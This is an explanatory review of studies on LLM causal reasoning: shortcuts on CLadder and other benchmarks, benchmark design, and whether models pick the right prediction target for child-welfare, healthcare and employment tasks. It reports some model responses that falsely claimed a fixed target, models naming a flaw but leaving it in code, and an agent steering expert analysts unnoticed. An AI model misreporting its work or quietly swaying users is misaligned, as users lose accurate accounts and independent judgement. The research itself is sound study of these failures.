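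The right answer is yes, and a model can find it by comparing the two numbers. When nothing influences both the coffee drinking and the alarm, the association equals the effect, so a model that can't tell them apart still answers correctly. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that comparing the first two probabilities gives nearly perfect accuracy on two of CLadder's ten question types, even though some of these questions include as many as seven. For another type, the wording alone determines the answer, which is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another and always "yes" if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

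Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest on superficial features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". They compared it with commercial language models on 9,866 newly generated questions. In the table, "reasoning" means the model could work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
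|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received it | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Misleading correlation in a selected group | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| What would have happened, given fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Clarke and colleagues also asked whether the gains from training a language model on CLadder questions come from reasoning or shortcuts. Four open models began with accuracies between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 training examples and 94% after 16,000. Models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate, which they would not expect if the models were learning to reason. They conclude that the gains most likely come from surface patterns. They give the same explanation for the high scores of commercial models, whose developers may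 have trained them on one of CLadder's many public copies.

Next, they removed parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of which variables influence which lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong.

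This is good evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, since a model can beat chance on a question about smoking and cancer without any numbers, just by knowing about smoking. It is weaker evidence that the newer models mainly use shortcuts. The random forest does no better than guessing on questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, so its shortcuts can't explain GPT-5.5's 94% on them. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 81.4% to 94.7% with no change in its training, which calculation explains better than memory. The models also miss the easiest shortcut, which is in the selected-group questions, where the answers depend only on the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of these wrong.

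Comparing older and newer models also can't show whether higher accuracy comes from greater capability or from training on CLadder data. Accuracy has risen steadily with release date, but newer models are both more capable and more likely to have trained on that data.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder's surface features, so the two benchmarks must share some cues. Oddly, GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered most of CLadder's counterfactual questions correctly but did no better than guessing on similar ones in CounterBench. A fault in the answer key, or in the prompt that asked for one-word answers,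 could also produce scores near 50%.

### Renaming the variables

Another possible shortcut is to answer from general knowledge and ignore the numbers. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested for this by replacing the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X1, while keeping the probabilities and the causal structure. On questions about interventions, five small open models averaged 61.8% with the ordinary names and 54.2% with placeholders, a drop of 7.6 points. The drop was nearly as large for nine much larger open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, whose average fell 6.7 points, from 64.2% to 57.5%.

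Among the small models, accuracy dropped most on familiar topics. It fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. We would expect this if the models had been relying on information learned in training.

However, some of the drop may come from garbled questions. In the coffee example, the program replaced "drinking" with "X2" but left "drink" alone, so the new version gives the probabilities for people who drink coffee and then asks whether "X2 coffee" makes the alarm more likely to ring. A reader has to guess what X2 means. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, because renaming made almost no difference on questions about association, or on CLadder questions that already used made-up words. But the models scored close to 50% on both sets before the renaming, which is about what guessing would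 achieve, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The pattern across topics is stronger evidence for Yu and Zhou's claim.

These figures also come from models that had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou did not test commercial models such as GPT-5.5.

When the researchers replaced every noun with a placeholder in two other benchmarks, the nine larger models lost about 30 points on one and about 18 on the other. Those benchmarks test everyday knowledge of causes and effects, so removing the nouns also removes much of what a good reasoner would need.

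### A test where the right answer is always no

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories instead of tables of probabilities. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model that concludes that the ball improves their scores has used an association to answer a question about intervention.

GPT-3.5 Turbo made that mistake in 17.3% of 1,360 cases of this kind, GPT-5.2 in 3.7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 1.5%. All three are old models. The newer results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from CLadder, which uses different questions, so they aren't comparable with these figures.

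The correct answer was to reject the claim in all 1,360 cases, so a program that always does so would score 100%. The lower error rates could therefore mean that later models understand interventions better, that they are more sceptical, or both. A smaller test of 100 cases helps to distinguish these explanations, because half of its claims are valid and rest on sound evidence such as a randomised trial. GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones, so its low error rate is not just scepticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected every invalid claim but accepted only 60% of the valid ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims and accepted 40% of the valid ones. All three models would have scored at least 96% if the test had contained only invalid claims.

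A model can also spot the problem and still answer wrongly. In another 1,000 cases, five older models identified the flaw in the argument 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all the cases they named the flaw and then gave an answer that didn't fit it.

### Can robustness benchmarks detect shortcuts?

Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by scoring models on data from a new source, such as another hospital or a later year. On many such benchmarks, the models that do best on data from the original source also do best on the new data. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a nearly straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line".

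Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern arises because the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift, not because shortcuts do little harm in practice. A test set can only expose a shortcut if following it lowers accuracy on that set.

Suppose there are two classifiers like those in the waterbird example. One uses only the background, and the other uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time, an invented figure.

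| Test pictures | Background matches bird | Accuracy from background | Accuracy from bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Another nature reserve | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 50% | 90% |

In the other reserve, the background classifier loses some accuracy but still scores higher, so a researcher would conclude that it is the more robust of the two. The other classifier scores higher only when backgrounds match fewer than 90% of the birds. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states the general condition: the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse in the test data or become much weaker relative to the noise. Then the strong positive link between the two accuracies disappears.

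Many well-known benchmarks don't use test data that reverses the cues a model learned in training. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of WILDS-FMoW, a set of satellite images in which the test images were taken several years after the training images. Many things change in that time, but the cues don't reverse. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they examined still showed "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on data like the training set also tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted test data.

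Even a benchmark designed to penalise shortcuts may not favour methods that avoid them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to clinical data. Methods designed to avoid shortcuts significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the cue was extremely strong and the researchers reversed it in the test data. In that case, ordinary models did worse than chance, and the specialised methods did better but still much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the cue.

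Average accuracy may still be a good guide for people choosing models in practice, because they mostly face moderate shifts. In the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, models that used every feature did best in both old and new domains. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) notes that accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, closely tracks accuracy on a later replication of it. The paper predicts that this link will weaken as the shift grows, because more of the features that a model has learned become misleading. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the stronger claim that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use.

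An average score can also hide failures on part of a test set. Suppose the background matches the bird in 800 of 1,000 test pictures. One model gets 90% of those right and 50% of the other 200, for a total of 82%. A second gets 95% and 40%, for a total of 84%. The second model has the higher average but does worse on the 200 pictures where the background shortcut fails.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches for subsets of new data on which higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy. In some widely used benchmarks, they found such a subset containing more than half of the new data. A search like this can turn up some examples by chance, so it is most convincing when the examples have something recognisable in common, as they report.

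Errors in the training labels can produce the same reversal across a whole test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the researchers added wrong labels to coloured pictures of digits and to satellite images, both of which contained spurious cues. With enough wrong labels, models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower on new data. On the satellite images, this didn't happen if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

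The two sides are mostly describing different shifts, so which one is right depends on the shift a model will face. A model that guides decisions may itself cause the harmful kind, as a rule that sends asthmatics home does by removing the intensive care that lowered their risk. In a benchmark built from hospitals that all rush asthmatics to intensive care, models that were more accurate at one hospital would also be more accurate at the others, a pattern called "accuracy on the line", but the results would not reveal this danger.

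### Designing a benchmark that exposes shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation between the cue and the answer in the test set. For CLadder, this would mean adding questions in which a correlation within a selected group does reflect an effect, so that "no" is sometimes wrong. Making the cue uninformative is usually better than reversing it. If 95% of waterbirds in the test appeared on land, a developer who knew this could get a high score by training a model to predict the opposite of what the background suggests.

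Designers can only break the correlations they know about, so they should publish the score of a simple model that sees only superficial features, as Clarke and colleagues recommend. GPT-5.5's 94.7% on CLadder looks less impressive beside a baseline of 86.8%, but it still closes 60% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A low baseline doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since a larger model may find cues that a random forest can't. When a program generates the benchmark, Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping both private so that developers can't train on the program's patterns.

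Another safeguard is to pair each question with an altered twin and give credit only when both answers are right. For example, a hospital gives a drug to its sickest patients, and 10% of them die, compared with 6% of the others. The question is whether these figures show that the drug raises the risk of death, and the answer is no. In the twin, the figures are the same, but the hospital tossed a coin to decide whether each of thousands of patients got the drug, so the answer is yes. A model that always answers no gets one of the two right but earns no credit.

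Matched pairs of images can test whether models rely on many kinds of shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading cues and generated pictures with and without them. For example, they asked models about the weather in pictures of a sunny day with and without an umbrella. They started from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and kept only cues that lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points, so the low scores on their benchmark don't measure how common the problem is.

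Geng and colleagues asked models causal questions, challenged their first answers, and then repeated the questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on versions of them with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This suggests the models had partly adapted to the original tasks, although some of the new versions may have been harder.

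Test data for models that guide decisions should include a change of policy. The invented hospital that gave few of its asthmatics intensive care would work, because a model that had learned from records elsewhere that asthmatics are at low risk would fail there. New treatment guidelines or a shortage of beds could provide similar tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions of this kind, such as a pandemic.

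Finally, a benchmark's authors should say what conclusion a score supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow an approach from psychological testing called validity theory. A score by itself supports an estimate of how well a model would do on more data of the same kind, provided that the test data are independent of the model, come as independent samples from a single source, and are numerous enough. Anything further requires extra assumptions, which they write as

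measurement and assumptions → inference.

They propose four steps: state the inference, list the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Suppose a developer wants to conclude from GPT-5.5's CLadder score that it can advise on interventions in new settings. This requires, among other things, that superficial features can't explain the score, that the model didn't learn the generator's patterns in training, and that it does as well on questions from other sources. The random forest's score counts against the first condition for several question types, nobody outside the company can check the second, and the CounterBench result counts against the third unless that test is flawed. For now, the score supports only a claim about how the model does on CLadder questions.

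Low scores also need careful interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a challenge in which every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. That could mean that such outcomes are unpredictable, that the sample was too small, or that important features were missing.

### When a shortcut is harmless

For some uses, a shortcut does no damage as long as it keeps working, and removing it can make the model worse at other tasks. When Yang, Lee and colleagues trained one model on pictures with misleading objects, its accuracy on unfamiliar cues of this kind rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. An app that sorts holiday photographs should probably use the background, and an insurer should keep the asthma pattern for the same reason.

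Answering benchmark questions correctly by using a shortcut doesn't show that a model has the ability being tested, because the shortcut works elsewhere only if the same correlation exists there. In CLadder, for example, certain questions always have the answer "no". A model can use that rule to answer them correctly, but the rule is no guide to choosing a treatment, since real treatment questions don't come from the program that wrote CLadder's.

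Users also need a way to find out when the correlation stops holding. The background classifier is the better choice as long as backgrounds match more than 90% of the birds, and its users can check this by labelling a few hundred new pictures each year. A hospital can't check the asthma pattern this way before acting on it, because the pattern will hold in new records until the hospital starts sending asthmatics home.

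## Whether language models notice the problem when they build predictors

Analysts now ask language models to write the code for predictive models, and often leave the choice of target to the language model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested this by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and employment, using data in which past decisions could have changed the outcomes. They checked whether the code would estimate the outcome without intervention, E[Y(0) | X], or only the outcome under the historical policy.

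### The requests

The child-welfare task is based on the Allegheny County hotline. It used 30,000 invented calls, of which the agency had investigated about 51%. On average, the risk of another report within six months was 30% without an investigation and 10% with one. The target was the risk without an investigation. In the healthcare task, the target was a patient's expected cost without a care-management programme, and in the employment task, it was a person's expected earnings without job training.

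Each request described the task, listed the columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. The child-welfare request also stated that investigated families were referred for services such as counselling and home visits, and that the predictions would inform future screening decisions. It contained the facts needed to spot the problem but asked only for a model of re-referral.

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each request, with different amounts of help, and collected 30 responses to each version from every model. Including those for a second child-welfare dataset, they collected 9,240 responses. They accepted the main methods from the section on estimating risk under a stated action, such as training only on untreated people. The table shows the percentage of responses that used an accepted method. The six older models date from August 2026 or earlier, and the five newer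 ones were available in September.

| Added to the request | Older: child welfare | Older: healthcare | Older: employment | Newer: child welfare | Newer: healthcare | Newer: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How decisions may affect outcomes, in plain words | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, with a brief mention of the target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
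| The same, with the target spelled out | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| The target in notation, and the ignorability assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An instruction to train only on untreated people | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Target, assumption and instruction together | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Results varied greatly between models. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 used an accepted method in 24 of its 30 child-welfare responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in seven and GPT-6 Sol in three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Among the older models, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 29 of the 36 unaided successes in employment. When given the plain description, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at least 28 times out of 30 in every field, while the other three older models succeeded at most ten times in any field.

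However, the plain description came close to describing the solution. In child welfare, it said that investigations might protect children. It also said that the code could use the screening decision during training, but that the finished model must not require it as an input, because staff would see the prediction before deciding. The newer models clearly can apply the right method once someone points out the problem, but a vaguer description might not work as well.

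### Naming the problem without fixing it

In many responses, the model described the problem in its explanation but left it in the code. Among the newer models' unaided responses, this happened in 57% of child-welfare cases (86 of 150), 40% of healthcare cases and 14% of employment cases. In child welfare, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this most often, raising the problem in 29 of 30 responses and fixing it in none. GPT-6 Astra raised it in 28 of 30 and also fixed it in none.

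Among these responses, 63 of the 86 in child welfare stated explicitly that the code did not estimate risk without an investigation, as did all 21 in employment but only 25 of the 60 in healthcare. An analyst who reads such a warning can ask for a different model, so responses with neither a fix nor a warning are more dangerous. By subtraction, there were at most 53 of these among the 150 child-welfare responses, 122 in healthcare and 12 in employment.

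A response can also include a false claim that the problem has been solved. One child-welfare response trained a predictor on all the calls and then described its output as the risk if the agency did not investigate. Among the older models, such misleading claims rose from 3.8% of responses without help to 8.1% with the three plain-language hints. The hints may have helped weaker models describe the target correctly without helping them choose the right method. Among the newer models, the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.15% with the same hints.

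Asking a model to check its own work helps only partly, so an analyst still has to look at which records the code trains on. In a follow-up on child welfare, Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were, as a percentage, that their choice of training data avoided distortion from the services families had received. The models could answer "N/A" if their approach did not attempt this. They answered "N/A" for 306 of the 410 responses that had used the wrong method, but gave a percentage for the other 104. The wording of the question also mattered. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when offered categories.

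### Assumptions that the responses left out

Training on untreated people gives the right answer only under ignorability and overlap. When told to use this method, the older models named at least one such assumption in 2.4% of successful responses, and the newer ones in 21.1%. The test was lenient, because a response could pass by naming one assumption without discussing whether it was plausible.

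The newer models named an assumption more often when they had to work out the method themselves. In the child-welfare task, they did so in 133 of the 139 responses to the plain description that Zhang and Coston could score for this, compared with 54 of 150 when the request specified the method. An analyst who gives exact instructions may therefore get correct code with no reminder of the assumptions it depends on.

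In the employment case, the newer models named an assumption in only seven of their 117 unaided successes. The omission matters because the people who received training came from a job-training programme, while most of the untrained people came from a separate household survey. If the two groups differed in ways the data don't record, code that passed the test could still give wrong predictions for people like the trainees.

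### Why the employment task may have been easier

The employment data are famous in causal inference research, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that literature. The researchers had renamed the columns and altered or removed some values to make the data harder to recognise, but a model might still recognise the kind of problem and recall the usual method.

A search for the names of the original sources complicates this explanation. It found them in 26.3% of the newer models' healthcare responses, where unaided success was rarest, but in only 1.6% of their employment responses. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model can use what it has learned without naming the source. The healthcare data come from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which is known for showing that cost is a poor proxy for need. Recalling that study could lead a model to focus on the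 proxy rather than on the effects of the care programme.

The models also had less reason to account for past decisions in the healthcare data. Only about 0.9% of patients were in the programme, so ten random rows would have a 91% chance of including no enrolled patients. Ignoring the programme would usually do little harm. Even if the programme halved the costs of everyone enrolled, average costs would fall by less than half a percent, although the error could be larger for groups with high enrolment. The same mistake would matter much more in child welfare, where the agency had investigated half of the calls. The 2% success rate in healthcare is therefore weak evidence of how often models would make a serious mistake.

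A better test of recall would put the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar setting and vary the share of people who received the intervention. If success depended on that share, the models would be responding to the data. Recall would be the more likely explanation if success depended mainly on how well known the setting was.

### Was plain prediction a reasonable answer?

Zhang and Coston's scoring assumes that the user wanted the risk without intervention. But the child-welfare request, as worded, was for a model of whether families would be re-referred, and a forecast under current practice fits that wording. Such a forecast would suit an agency planning next year's staffing.

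But the request also mentioned future screening decisions, and a forecast under the old policy can make families look safe because investigations help them. The best response would probably have explained both readings and asked which one the user meant, or provided both models. A response that built the forecast and labelled it honestly was less helpful, but better than one that recommended the forecast for screening without a warning. The main success rate counts both of these responses as failures, so it should be read together with the number of warnings.

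The study also tests only one target and a few related methods for estimating it. An employment agency with few training places might instead want to know who would gain most from them, which requires estimating the effect of training. A language model that passes this test may still use a poor proxy for the outcome, the wrong population or the wrong prediction time.

The scoring was reliable for the code but less so for the explanations. Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the models tested, judged all the responses. Its labels for whether the code estimated the right target matched an author's in all 250 checked responses from older models and in 170 of 171 from newer ones. Its labels for whether an explanation raised the problem matched the author's in 95 of the 105 responses in the main check of newer models. The 57% figure depends on both judgements, so it is less certain than the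 success rates. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so some accepted responses may contain bugs.

### Analysts who follow their agent

An experienced analyst might catch a badly chosen target but may also accept an agent's suggestions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

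*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a study in which participants, all experienced in causal inference, analysed data on a policy and recommended whether to expand or end it. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, but the participants didn't know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

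Switching the agent's preference from one option to the other changed the chance that an analyst chose a given option by 72 percentage points. If the agents had no influence, analysts would have chosen the favoured option about half the time. Analysts agreed with the agent most often, 92% of the time, on how to measure the outcome, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report. That decision is the most similar to choosing a target.

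Some participants stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, they changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of participants justified their choices with the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asking analysts why they chose a target may therefore not reveal that the agent chose it.

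The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts supported expanding the programme 54% of the time when the agent favoured expansion and 36% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices that produced the numbers.

The trial doesn't show that experts would follow an agent into a clear mistake. Both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's advice could be a sensible way to save time. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their influence. Three of the 50 participants made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without an agent, though those 11 were less experienced on average.

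The trial is still relevant to badly chosen targets, because a bad choice of target can look like an ordinary judgement call. A forecast of recorded outcomes is legitimate, and its code runs without errors, so an analyst who accepts it for a screening decision may not realise that there was a choice of target.

### When agents can run experiments

An agent that can run experiments need not rely on records of past decisions, but it has to choose the right experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether agents do this, using simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. Each agent had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to adjust. It could measure the system as it was running, or change the controls and observe the results on 400 new units.

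A hidden causal model determined the results. The researchers assigned the controls' roles at random, so an agent couldn't succeed by recalling how real greenhouses work. To pass, it had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model passed in less than 4%.

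Some of the systems resembled the asthma case, because relying on the records would lead someone to move a control in the wrong direction. GPT-6 Astra fixed 56% of these systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 38%.

The agents failed at different points. Both GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in nearly 90% of cases, but they tried a combination and setting that worked in only about half. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the right direction in only 44%. Once any agent had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Choosing what to test was therefore a bigger obstacle than acting on a good result.

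Starting from correlations did little harm as long as an experiment followed. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. But the program couldn't explain the causes well, and neither it nor any agent could reliably repair systems with two independent faults.

In a second set of tasks, the benchmark specified which causal question agents should answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had almost never repaired a system, answered up to 90% of the main questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 94%. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, reached only 77%. Answering a stated causal question and working out what to investigate seem to be partly separate abilities. Similarly, the newer models in the child-welfare study nearly always used the right method when someone pointed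 out the problem, but often didn't without help.

The differences between agents are uncertain, because most of the repair results come from only 54 systems. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same systems in three separate runs. The rules also let agents see only the latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the full history, its pass rate was 56%, up from 41% in its first run.

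GPT-6.1 Sol is a later version of the GPT-6 Sol model that Zhang and Coston tested. Neither study covers models released after October 2026. The newer models tested did much better than the older ones, so these results could soon be out of date.

### What data-science benchmarks score

*CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more of an analyst's work than coding. An agent has to choose a method and variables, calculate the effect and interpret the result. The more than 300 causal questions come from scientific papers, textbooks, well-known datasets and synthetic scenarios. All seven leading models tested did consistently worse on real datasets. *InterveneBench* (2026) criticises *CauSciBench* for supplying the data in advance and focusing on calculation, which leaves out designing the study's assumptions.

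Many other data-science benchmarks test whether code works or produces an accurate model. Some also examine the analyst's choices, and Zhang and Coston describe two of these in their review. BLADE compares an agent's variables and statistical models with those of experts, and StatFormBench tests whether a language model can classify a statistical task and identify the relevant variables. These benchmarks come closer to testing the choice of a target, but an agent could identify the right columns for a re-referral model and still train it on all the calls.

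*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems and found that most concentrated on exploring data and building models. They neglected the last stage, monitoring the model in use, and the first, understanding what the organisation needs, which is when someone should decide what to predict.

A benchmark that scores accuracy on held-out records can penalise an agent for choosing the right target. Take the averages from the child-welfare data, and suppose for simplicity that every child has the same risk and that the agency investigated calls at random. The recorded risk is then

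0.49 × 30% + 0.51 × 10% = 19.8%.

An agent that predicts this recorded risk has a Brier score of 0.159 on the held-out records. One that predicts 30%, the correct risk without an investigation, scores 0.169, which is worse. If the agency stopped investigating, the first agent would score 0.220 and the second 0.210.

The size of the penalty depends on the data and the measure. It would be tiny in healthcare, where so few patients were in the programme. In this simplified example, both agents would have an AUC of 0.5, because each predicts the same risk for everyone. But if past decisions have changed the order of people's recorded risks, as in the pneumonia example, the agent with the right target can score worse on AUC too.

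Agents often try several models and keep the one with the best held-out score. An agent that did this could build the right model and then discard it because it scored lower. Training on untreated people also leaves fewer records, about half as many in child welfare, which can lower the model's score further.

A benchmark could avoid this by scoring the choice of target separately from the accuracy of the predictions. Synthetic data such as Zhang and Coston's would make both scores possible, because whoever generates the data knows the risk each child would face if no one investigated. The benchmark could then run an agent's code and compare the predictions with those risks, even for children whose calls the agency investigated.
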